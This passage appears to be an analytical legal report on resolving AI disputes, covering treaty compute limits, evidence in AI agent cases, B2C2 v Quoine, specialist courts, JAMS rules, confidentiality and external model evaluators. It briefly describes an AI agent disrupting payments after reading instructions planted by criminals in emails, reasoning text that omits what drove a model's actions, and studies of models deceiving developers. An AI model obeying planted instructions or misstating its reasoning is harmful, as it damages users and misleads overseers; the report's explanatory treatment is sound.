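Suppose the company stops pretraining at a loss of 0.71 and then spends ten times its usual budget on reinforcement learning, producing a model far more capable than either state expected. The accusing state would appeal to good faith and to the treaty's purpose of limiting capability. The other state would reply that the loss complies with the treaty's limit. If the text clearly refers to loss after pretraining, the arbitrators would probably accept that reply, because they cannot add a limit that the states left out.

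The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar result. It limited the number and total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers, which could weigh up to 10,000 tons each. Several navies responded by building cruisers up to that limit.

A treaty can close some of these gaps by using several measures and testing models after all their training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* caps later training separately, at 10²³ operations, so a company could not avoid the limits by moving its effort to reinforcement learning. The draft also lets the head of its enforcement agency tighten the computing limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's council approves it.

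Such rapid changes would cause their own disputes. A company might be halfway through a legal training run when the limit drops, and its government would say it never agreed to the new figure. The treaty should specify whether a run already under way may finish under the old limit or has to stop, and who pays for the wasted computing power if it stops.

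## Specialist courts and technical evidence

The accused state in the inspection case could not account for all its extra computing because its system deleted some of the records after a week. Missing records will often be a problem in court too, both for companies and for their victims. Judges and arbitrators cannot decide who is to blame for an AI system's mistake until they know what the system did, and the company that ran it usually holds most of the evidence.

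### Proving what an AI system did

In the agent incident case, the victims would first have to show which version of the agent was running. Developers often update their models, sometimes without changing the name customers see. The version on sale at trial may therefore differ from the one that disrupted the payments, and nobody can test the old version if the developer has deleted it.

The victims would also need everything the agent was told. An agent acts on its developer's standing instructions, the customer's request, and any emails or web pages it reads, which could contain instructions planted by a criminal. The seller, the model's developer and the bank may each hold only part of the log. Even a complete log may show which payments the agent stopped but not why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can leave out what influenced the result.

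Experts would then try to make the agent fail again. Most AI models generate words partly at random, so the same input can produce different results. If the agent fails three times in every 1,000 attempts, an expert who repeats the task 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. The expert would need about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Finally, the victims would normally have to show that a different design would probably have prevented the loss. Suppose they argue that the seller should have required human approval for large batches of payments. In 10,000 test runs, the agent fails 30 times without approval and six times with it. Approval prevents 80% of failures, so it would probably have prevented this one. But if the agent fails 18 times with approval, approval prevents only 40% of failures, and the victims may lose the case.

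Courts might relax this requirement. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports a suggestion that English judges could treat causation differently if AI's opacity makes the comparison scientifically impossible. It also describes an existing exception for losses that several wrongdoers caused together. Each wrongdoer can be liable for contributing materially to the loss, even if the victim cannot show that this wrongdoer's mistake alone made the difference.

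Even the place where a company trained its model can be hard to prove. New Law Journal's *Getty v Stability AI* (2025) reports that the photo agency Getty accused Stability AI of using its pictures to train an image generator, but could not prove that the training took place in the UK.

### B2C2 v. Quoine

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also the exchange's main market-maker, which means it constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal described how a small oversight led to a very expensive dispute.

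On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers. By 19 April, very few offers to trade ether for bitcoin were left.

Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, an English trading company. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins per ether, but B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to default to 10 when it lacked market data.

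B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins in 13 trades. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a completed order as irreversible. B2C2 then sued Quoine.

In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it, or should have known. But no human on either side knew about the trades as they happened. Simon Thorley, sitting as the only judge, held that the relevant knowledge was Boonen's when he wrote the program, and ruled for B2C2.

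The Court of Appeal agreed by four to one, but added that anything the programmer or operator learned before the trade also counts. Otherwise a company could discover an error and leave its software running to profit from it. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

The evidence did not show this. Boonen had twice lowered the fallback price, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoins and then to 10. The judges accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

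Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of the actual trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance considered computers "outworkers, not overlords", and thought Quoine should have been able to undo the trades because this would not have harmed B2C2 or anyone else.

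The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards, and that traders who let software make their contracts had given up the chance to review each one. This is a fair point about ordinary bad trades, but Mance's answer is better for a price that everyone recognised as an error within hours.

B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, though the Court of Appeal reversed Thorley's finding that Quoine had held the bitcoins on trust. Thorley refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoins because their price had risen so much, which left B2C2 with a claim for damages.

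### If the software can learn

Both courts relied on the fact that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Thorley expected the law to develop further, particularly for an AI system that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose a trading agent learns from experience to ask for 250 times the market price whenever offers run short. Nobody chose that price, and the programmers may never have known about it. Under the majority's test, the trades would probably stand unless whoever ran the agent noticed the behaviour beforehand and let it continue. A company would therefore be safer knowing less about its own agent. A court could reduce this incentive by asking what proper testing would have revealed, but the majority's approach also requires the company to have acted unconscionably.

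Mance's test would apply to a learning agent without much change, because it looks at the trade and not at how the software works. It would help less with smaller errors, because a reasonable trader might think a price 20% above the market was simply a good deal. A court would also hesitate to undo the trades if the agent had already resold the bitcoins to an innocent buyer.

Fraud claims raise a similar question about whose state of mind matters. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* discusses an English case brought by SKAT, the Danish tax authority. The court distinguished between exploiting SKAT's automated system and deceiving SKAT. A company whose AI agent pays a false invoice may therefore have to prove that the company relied on a false statement, not just that somebody tricked the agent.

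### Tyndaris and the K1 supercomputer

An English court nearly had to deal with a learning system, K1, in 2020. Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, had agreed in 2017 to use K1 to invest for a client, VWM. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), K1 was meant to predict market sentiment from live news and social media. VWM wanted it to trade without human intervention, to avoid emotion and bias.

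Live trading began in December 2017, and VWM's notional investment peaked at $2.5 billion. VWM lost about $22 million, including $20 million in one day in February 2018, and told Tyndaris to stop trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do.

The court would have had to decide how K1 worked, how Tyndaris had tested it and how much human supervision was appropriate. Other possible defendants included Tyndaris's chief executive, who had marketed K1 personally, and the software's developer, both mentioned in NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?* But Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025) notes that the parties settled in May 2020, before any judgment on these questions.

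Simmons & Simmons expected that defendants might one day blame a loss on an AI system's independent decision, and doubted that this would persuade a court. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Collyer Bristow reports that a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline liable. That case was much easier to prove than Tyndaris because it concerned what the chatbot had told one customer, not how a trading system reached its decisions.

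### Three specialist courts

A specialist court is a national court or division with judges and procedures for technical or international commercial cases. All the courts in the table could hear a dispute about AI.

| | Singapore International Commercial Court | Dubai's Digital Economy Court | London's Technology and Construction Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Singapore judges and foreign commercial judges | International judges, one of them in charge of the division | English judges who specialise in technical disputes |
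| Jurisdiction | International commercial cases, by written agreement or transfer from Singapore's High Court | Cases linked to Dubai's financial centre, or by agreement | Ordinary English rules, so no agreement is necessary |
| Expert evidence | Mostly the parties' own experts | The parties' experts, with the court's permission | The parties' experts or a joint expert, with permission; assessors possible |
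| Joinder | Possible without the new party's consent, except for foreign states | Possible if the court has jurisdiction over the new party | Possible if the court has jurisdiction over the new party |
| Appeal | To the Court of Appeal, unless the parties agree otherwise | With permission, but narrower for consumer claims | To the Court of Appeal, with permission |
| Relevant cases | *B2C2*, about fixed trading software | Mainly cryptocurrency | Mainly software and IT projects |

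The Singapore court's power to add parties could help in the compute contract case. If the developer sued the supplier there, the supplier might be able to bring in the chip seller without the consent that an arbitral tribunal would need. The chip seller could still object if its own contract with the supplier provided for arbitration. Business Courts Blog's *Singapore’s International Commercial Court Issues a Decision of Worldwide Significance* particularly praises the court's judges, who include former judges from Delaware, Australia and Hong Kong.

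Dubai's division is the only one of the three whose rules name AI as a reason to bring a case there. It belongs to the courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), which work in English under a common-law system. These courts have accepted cases from anywhere in the world since 2011 if the parties agree, and the division's rules took effect in December 2022, according to Mondaq's *The court of the future*. Michael Black, who devised the rules, was previously a deputy judge of London's Technology and Construction Court (The National (2023)).

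Under the DIFC Courts' *Part 58 Digital Economy Court*, hearings take place remotely unless the court orders otherwise. A simpler track covers claims of up to 500,000 dirhams (about $136,000). For claims of up to 100,000 dirhams, the court normally decides on the documents alone, generally within 28 days of the last submissions. This procedure might suit a shopkeeper with a $2,000 loss in the agent incident case, but the court would still need jurisdiction over the seller.

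London's Technology and Construction Court has the most experience of large software failures. In *CIS General Insurance v IBM*, it heard a £132 million claim over a new insurance IT system in an eight-week trial, according to Twenty Essex's profile of the barrister Lawrence Akka. The customer won about £13 million in 2021, and the Court of Appeal raised this to roughly £80 million the next year because it read an exclusion clause differently. If the dispute had been arbitrated under the Model Law, the customer could not have appealed on that point.

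London's two best-known AI disputes went to other courts. Tyndaris sued in the Commercial Court and Getty in the Chancery Division, which hears intellectual property claims. The legal basis of a claim often determines the court, even when the hardest questions are technical. None of the three specialist courts is yet known for a ruling on how a machine-learning system behaved.

### The JAMS rules for AI disputes

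Parties who prefer arbitration can use the rules that JAMS (2024) wrote for AI disputes. The current version dates from June 2024. The rules apply if the parties choose them, and can apply to other AI-related cases at JAMS if the parties have not chosen different rules.

If the parties cannot agree on a single arbitrator, JAMS sends them at least five names. It proposes only people it has approved for technical disputes, if they are available. Each side can strike out two names and ranks the rest.

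A developer makes its model or training data available to one or more experts in a secured environment that it sets up, and does not have to send them to the other side. The experts may not take anything out. If both sides ask, the arbitrator chooses the experts, preferably from a JAMS list. These experts answer the arbitrator's questions in a written report and can testify at the hearing. The parties split the cost equally unless the arbitrator decides otherwise.

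The original version of April 2024 allowed opinions on an AI system only from experts whom both sides had agreed on or the arbitrator had chosen. Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* objected that this could stop a party from presenting its case fully. The June version dropped the restriction.

The same article criticises the definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can complete tasks "that would otherwise require cognition". This definition could include an ordinary database, so a company might use the inspection rule to keep routine business systems away from the other side's lawyers.

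A bigger weakness is that the developer controls the testing conditions. It could provide a newer version of the model, or too little computing power to repeat a task 1,000 times. The rules do not expressly forbid this. An arbitrator could order a fairer test, but only if somebody notices the problem. A customer could avoid much of this by requiring in its contract that the developer keep the old version and the full logs, and provide enough computing power for testing.

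The timetable is short. Unless the arbitrator extends it, the parties have 75 days after the first conference to gather evidence from witnesses and 105 days for expert evidence. The hearing must start by day 135, which leaves 30 days to review the expert evidence. That is probably enough to establish what a chatbot told a customer, but very tight for a system like K1.

JAMS can merge cases with different parties if they share questions of fact or law, and an arbitrator can decide whether to admit a third party. But a company that never agreed to arbitrate can normally refuse to join.

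### Who should choose the expert?

In English-speaking countries, each side usually hires its own experts. In *B2C2*, Quoine's expert explained how the other side's software passed a price through several layers of trading strategies. Lawyers can cross-examine these experts, and each expert has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. But the parties choose experts likely to help them, and victims may not be able to afford one as good as the developer's.

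One expert appointed by the tribunal costs less than two hired by the parties, and works for neither side. But if that expert makes a wrong assumption, there may be nobody with the same knowledge to challenge it. The arbitrators must also know what to ask. A good compromise is to let each side hire an expert but require the two to run the tests together and list what they still disagree about.

A technical assessor sits with the judge as an adviser but does not decide anything, unlike the expert panels that companies can create by contract to make binding decisions. English judges have long used experienced mariners as assessors in cases about collisions at sea. Lawyers do not normally cross-examine assessors, but since a 2005 ruling the parties in collision cases have been able to see and comment on their advice.

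Suppose one expert ran the agent 100 times and saw no failures, while the other ran it 10,000 times and saw 30. Both results fit a failure rate of 0.3%, and an assessor could explain this to a judge who might otherwise think that one expert must be wrong.

### Do AI disputes need technically trained judges?

Abbott and Garrie (2024), who helped write the JAMS rules, consider most existing arbitration and mediation poorly equipped for AI disputes. JAMS's *Pioneering Dispute Resolution* argues that arbitrators with technical experience make better-informed decisions. JAMS sells the services of such arbitrators, but the idea has a precedent in Germany's Federal Patent Court, where three of the five judges who decide whether a patent is invalid have technical qualifications.

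The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when judges trust software too easily. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because of false shortfalls in an accounting system called Horizon. Under English law, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants could not get the records that might have provided it. A judge who understood software might have insisted on seeing those records.

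But a lawyer eventually exposed the problem in court. In 2019 Peter Fraser, a judge of the Technology and Construction Court, heard experts from both sides, examined records of known errors and found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Experts and documents were more useful to him than an engineering degree would have been.

A judge's technical degree would not have settled *B2C2*, because the appeal judges agreed on how the software worked and disagreed about the law. Much of Tyndaris's case would also have depended on familiar questions, such as what the seller promised and whether it was true. Technical training also goes out of date, and the parties can't cross-examine a judge about the judge's private beliefs.

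The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that the taskforce reached this view while recognising that AI can be unpredictable and opaque. The taskforce's view supports letting non-specialist judges decide the legal questions, but it does not show that they will understand the technical evidence.

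The case for requiring every judge in an AI dispute to have a technical degree is therefore weak, especially as few people are qualified in both law and a technical field. Basic training is easier to arrange. A judge can learn in a day to ask which version of the model the experts tested and how many times they ran it. The judge also has to act early, because experts cannot examine a model the developer has deleted. An order in the first week to keep the model and its logs may affect the result more than anything the experts do later.

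## Confidentiality and public accountability

A developer required to preserve a model and its logs for the experts will usually ask that nobody else see them. It may have good reasons, because criminals could exploit a published flaw and a rival could benefit from training records. But secrecy can also leave other customers using a product that a tribunal has already found faulty.

### What confidentiality covers

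A private hearing excludes outsiders, but privacy alone does not prevent a party from describing the hearing to a journalist. A duty of confidence forbids such disclosure and normally covers the documents and the award as well.

Whether the parties owe each other a duty of confidentiality depends on the seat and the arbitration rules. English and Singapore courts treat the duty as an implied term of arbitration agreements, with exceptions for disclosures the law requires. Australia's High Court rejected this approach in *Esso v. Plowman* (1995), as did Sweden's Supreme Court in the *Bulbank* case (2000). The main arbitration institutions in London and Hong Kong impose the duty in their rules, while the ICC has traditionally left tribunals to order confidentiality if a party asks. In the compute contract case, both companies would probably owe the duty because the seat is Singapore, even if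 their contract did not mention it.

Trade-secret protection covers particular information, such as model weights, and is available on request in almost any forum. A judge can seal a document, close the courtroom for an hour or show the evidence only to lawyers and experts who promise not to pass it on.

A government may also cite state secrecy to withhold evidence even from the judges. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders about its warships' passage through Albanian waters. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. The accused state in the inspection case could cite that ruling if it withheld records from a military site, unless the treaty required it to account for every chip.

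| Forum | Hearing | Must the parties keep quiet? | What the public can usually read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial arbitration | Private | Depends on the seat, rules and contract | Nothing, unless the parties agree or go to court |
| Expert determination | Private, if there is one | Depends on the contract | Nothing |
| Investor-state arbitration | Depends on the treaty and rules | Depends on the treaty, rules and tribunal's orders | Often the award and main orders |
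| National courts, including specialist courts | Open | Usually not | The judgment and some of the file |
| International Court of Justice | Open, unless the Court or the parties close it | Only before the Court releases the written arguments | Judgments and most written arguments |
| Claims commission | Usually private | Depends on the founding instrument | Decisions or summaries |
| Treaty body | Usually for member states only | Depends on the treaty | Whatever the members release |

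Court proceedings are usually public, but the Singapore International Commercial Court can close a hearing and seal the file at a party's request. It is more willing to do so if the dispute has little connection with Singapore. An arbitration can lose its confidentiality if the loser challenges the award or the winner has to enforce it in open court.

### Who else needs to know

Suppose a bank in the agent incident case arbitrates against the seller, and the tribunal finds that the agent freezes payments whenever it reads a certain kind of email. Every other customer with the same version faces the same risk, but only the bank and the seller know about it. The other customers need to know which version is faulty, what triggers the fault and whether a fix exists, but not the source code or the size of the award.

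Regulators need the same facts, and probably the test results. Secrecy also affects a state's duty of due diligence, because the seller's home government cannot act on a warning it never receives, and states harmed by the next failure will find it harder to prove that the government ignored a warning.

When their government is a party, taxpayers need to know the amount of any award and the reasons for it, because they pay if the government loses. In the inspection case, even a state outside the treaty may want to know whether its neighbour is training a forbidden model. The public has less reason to know about the compute contract case, since it mainly concerns which of two companies pays for late chips.

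### The transparency rules for investor claims

States have done most to open up investor-state arbitration, which traditionally took place behind closed doors, according to the UN Information Service in Vienna. UNCITRAL's 2014 transparency rules require publication of the main written arguments, orders and awards, and open hearings to the public. Outsiders may ask to make submissions. The tribunal can protect confidential business information, and a state need not release information if it considers the release contrary to its essential security interests.

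The transparency rules apply automatically only to arbitrations that use UNCITRAL's arbitration rules and are brought under treaties concluded since 1 April 2014, and states can exclude them. UNCITRAL (2025) reviewed such treaties and found that 127 included the transparency rules and 71 excluded them, although 17 of those 71 had some transparency provisions of their own.

The United Nations' *Mauritius Convention on Transparency* (2014) extends the rules to older treaties. The rules apply if both the state facing the claim and the investor's home state have joined. If only the state facing the claim has joined, they apply when the investor agrees. An investor cannot use a most-favoured-nation clause to get around the convention.

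The first nine members of the United Nations Convention on Transparency were Australia, Benin, Bolivia, Cameroon, Canada, Gambia, Iraq, Mauritius and Switzerland. The EU became the tenth in September 2025, and the convention took effect for it on 25 March 2026, according to UNCITRAL's *The European Union approves the United Nations Convention on Transparency* (2025). The EU's membership does not extend the rules to its member states' own investment treaties, and none of those states was among the first nine members. The United States and China have not joined either, so the convention would apply to few disputes between a leading AI power and another's companies.

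ICSID's 2022 rules apply to cases begun since July 2022. ICSID publishes orders after removing confidential information, and if the parties disagree about what to remove, the tribunal decides. ICSID publishes the award unless a party objects within 60 days. If a party does object, ICSID can still publish excerpts of the legal reasoning. The public may watch a hearing unless either party objects, so a company or state with something to hide can easily close it.

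#### The European Commission's request in Huawei v. Sweden

Huawei filed its claim over Sweden's 5G ban a few months before ICSID's 2022 arbitration rules took effect, so they did not apply. In April 2024 the European Commission asked to file a written submission, see the case documents and speak at the hearing. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024), the tribunal allowed it to submit up to 20 pages on the EU's rules and policy on 5G security, and refused its other requests.

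The arbitrators considered whether the Commission could help with an issue in the case, whether it knew something the parties did not, and whether it had a significant interest. The Commission met all three tests on 5G policy, because it had helped to create that policy and both sides relied on it. It also wanted to discuss how much freedom EU law gives member states over their own security. The arbitrators refused this request, because international law determines how far they should defer to Sweden.

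Huawei objected that the Commission was hostile. In 2023 the Commission had described Huawei and ZTE as "materially higher risks" than other suppliers and endorsed their exclusion. The tribunal agreed that the Commission was not neutral, but reasoned that an outsider with a significant interest did not have to be. The Commission's submission would not count as evidence, and each side could answer it in 20 pages. However, the Commission's earlier statements disqualified it from acting as an independent expert on EU law.

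The European Commission did not get the documents because it could explain EU policy without them. Its officials could not attend the hearings because the parties had agreed to keep them closed and Huawei opposed the Commission's entire request. A consumer group, with less expertise and no official role, would probably have had more trouble gaining access.

The outcome might have been similar under ICSID's 2022 rules, because Huawei could still have objected to an open hearing and to sharing the documents. Under the 2014 UNCITRAL rules, the public could have watched the whole hearing except the parts that dealt with protected information. The published orders let outsiders follow the timetable but reveal little about the evidence, including the documents from the Swedish regulator's file that, according to ICSID, Huawei had to submit after the hearing.

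### Nigeria and the $11 billion award

Nigeria's dispute with Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID) is the strongest recent argument against secrecy in arbitrations with states. P&ID, a small company registered in the British Virgin Islands, signed a contract in 2010 to build a gas-processing plant in Nigeria, but the plant was never built. In 2017 arbitrators in a confidential case ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion, mainly for the profits P&ID would have made over 20 years. With interest, the debt grew to about $11 billion.

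Nigeria challenged the awards in London. In *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*, decided in October 2023, the judge found that P&ID had obtained them by fraud, including bribery (Knowles, 2023). He said P&ID had succeeded "only by practising the most severe abuses of the arbitral process" (quoted in New Law Journal). The court set the awards aside.

Three very experienced arbitrators had missed the fraud. Knowles invited a debate about whether arbitration can root out corruption, according to CMS's *In overturning USD 11 billion award for fraud, High Court invites discussion*. He also questioned whether cases of this size involving a state should be confidential, because confidentiality prevents the press and public from noticing that something is wrong.

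An open hearing might have helped, because Nigerian journalists or members of parliament could have asked why the country's lawyers contested so little with billions of dollars at stake. But much of the evidence of fraud came from Nigerian criminal investigators and from bank records that Nigeria obtained through American courts, so publicity alone did not expose it. Even after the award became public, the British politician Priti Patel called Nigeria's challenge a "scandal", according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2023). Even with open hearings, arbitrators would still need to ask for documents when a huge claim is weakly defended.

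### The case for privacy, and the replies

AI companies can point out that a leak of model weights would be unusually harmful. A thief could run the model, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy. But a tribunal rarely needs the weights in its file. Experts can test the model in a secured environment, as the JAMS rules provide, and the award can describe the results.

Deciding what to publish is harder when a case involves a security flaw, because an award that explains how to make an agent empty bank accounts also shows attackers how to do it. Software researchers often give the manufacturer about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. That may be too short for AI, because developers cannot always remove a weakness from a trained model, and several companies' models may share it. The tribunal could still warn customers that a version is unsafe without explaining how to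 attack it. Within days of being robbed, Binance published an account of the theft, but it was describing one attack rather than an unrepaired weakness in a product it sold to others.

Privacy also makes settling easier. A seller may admit a fault and pay quickly if the admission will not lead to 50 more claims, and a victim may prefer $2,000 now to a public judgment years later. But these settlements do some harm to the next victim.

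In 2013 General Motors settled confidentially with the parents of a woman who had died in a crash. Their expert had discovered that the company changed a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number. General Motors began recalling cars five months later, and its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims, most of them over earlier crashes. The parents had sued in an ordinary court, so moving AI disputes out of arbitration would not by itself end secret settlements. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act addresses the problem more directly by making an agreement unenforceable to the extent that it conceals a public hazard.

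Confidentiality also makes repeat failures hard to spot. If seven customers arbitrate separately against the same seller, each tribunal may treat the failure as isolated, while the seller and its lawyers know about all seven. Defenders of privacy can reply that open courts also missed the repeated failures of the Post Office's Horizon system, where the Post Office told people that nobody else had reported problems. Open hearings helped little until somebody connected the cases and obtained the error records.

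Secret awards also create no body of decisions for others to follow. Two companies that disagree about whether generating training data counts as training cannot find out how earlier tribunals interpreted similar contract terms. Publication would not guarantee consistency, because arbitrators do not have to follow each other's awards and a ruling on one contract may be of little help in interpreting the next. But it would reduce the disadvantage of a start-up in its first arbitration, which does not know the many unpublished awards that large law firms and busy arbitrators already know.

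Overall, the arguments for privacy justify withholding particular information. They rarely justify hiding that a product failed, or why.

### Incident reports that a contract cannot prevent

A confidentiality clause cannot override a legal duty to report an AI incident. Courts do not enforce promises to break the law, and arbitration rules that impose confidentiality normally exempt disclosures that the law requires.

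California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids these developers from using contracts to stop employees responsible for safety from reporting certain serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report. A developer that first learns of an incident from an expert's report in a private arbitration would still have to tell the authorities.

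Many disputes will fall outside these laws, which define incidents mainly by deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model. California sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The agent incident case involves $400 million of purely financial loss, so the seller would probably have nothing to report. The law may not apply to the seller at all if it built its agent on another company's model. Customers, victims and arbitrators have no reporting duty.

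A report to the state does not warn other users, because California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and the emergency services office is to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. These laws stop companies from using a contract to hide the worst incidents from officials, but they leave many ordinary product failures uncovered.

### What outside evaluators may publish

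AI companies face the same conflict when they let outsiders test their models, and in 2026 they began to write detailed terms for this testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company instead gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

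Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, started work inside Anthropic in October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

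The power to keep evidence confidential matters a great deal in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

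The chair of the UK House of Commons business committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish operations, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep research methods from its rivals, but that reason does less to explain why it could not show them to a few legislators under strict conditions.

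OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations that will work with the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme was much narrower. For example, none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

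Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, can use what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. It acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has less access than an employee.

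| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November assessment) | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether METR's findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How removals and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
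| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information and all results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table, because a company may use its most capable models internally before it releases them. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than sending them only to management, but the committee belongs to the organisation Transluce is assessing.

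All of these agreements let the evaluator tell the public that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. Few arbitration agreements include a similar right, and a party bound by a strict confidentiality clause may not even be able to confirm that a case exists.

### Publishing enough without publishing everything

A tribunal could publish an award after removing the secrets in it. In the agent incident case, it might keep the agent's name and version, the test results and the legal reasoning, and remove the source code, the customers' names and the details of any unrepaired flaw. The arbitrators should decide what to remove, because each party will be tempted to cut whatever embarrasses it. They should decide this before issuing the final award, since their powers largely end then.

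Publication can also be delayed. Since 2019, the ICC's policy has been to publish awards at least two years after the parties receive them, unless a party objects. A case that takes the median 23 months would therefore become public almost four years after it began, at the earliest. Lawyers could still use the award as a precedent, but customers would have stopped using the faulty version of the AI system long before.

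A safety finding could reach a regulator much sooner if the contract required the tribunal to send a short notice within ten days of finding a serious fault. The notice would state the affected versions, the trigger and any available repair. The seller would worry that officials might use the notice to fine it, and might fight harder over every test. The parties could reduce this problem by keeping blame and compensation out of the notice, much as air-accident investigators look for causes without deciding who is liable. They would also have to name the regulators, because banks in other countries might hear nothing if the notice went only to the seller's home country.

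When evidence must stay secret for a long time, a tribunal can examine it in private and publish its reasons. METR has tried something similar with Anthropic's risk reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. Readers learned about a specific disagreement without seeing the private evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) compared the public and full versions of an Anthropic report and assessed whether the company's stated reasons for removing material were justified.

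An arbitral tribunal could appoint a similar reviewer to read the full award and certify that the published version is not misleading. The tribunal would need strict controls on access to the evidence. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing.

Closed evidence is more troubling when it is hidden from one of the parties as well as the public. English courts sometimes allow this in national security cases and appoint a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party. The advocate generally cannot discuss it with that party, who may be the only person able to explain a suspicious email. In a commercial AI case, showing the evidence to the other side's outside lawyers and experts is usually enough.

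The inspection case may leave no such choice, because the accused state will not let a rival's lawyers read its military records. A neutral team could examine them and publish how much computing power went to training, how much to other work, and how much the team could not account for. Other governments would have to trust these figures, so they should help choose the team's members before anyone knows which state will be accused.

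## Proposals for a new AI tribunal

A permanent body for AI disputes would let governments choose neutral decision-makers before anyone is accused. No group of states has set one up yet. They could add special rules and a list of arbitrators to an existing institution, form a chamber of an existing court, create a new tribunal by treaty, or agree on a claims commission before a disaster happens.

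### Four designs and their records

#### Special rules and a list of arbitrators

The Permanent Court of Arbitration administers arbitrations and has no permanent bench of judges. It handled 251 cases in 2025, 53 of them new (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026). In 2011 it adopted special rules for disputes about outer space.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Optional Rules for Arbitration of Disputes Relating to Outer Space Activities* (2011) are open to states, international organisations and companies. On a tribunal of three, each side appoints one arbitrator and those two choose the third. If a party refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the Court's Secretary-General can do it. A state that agrees to the rules gives up its immunity from suit in that dispute, but its property stays protected unless it expressly agrees otherwise.

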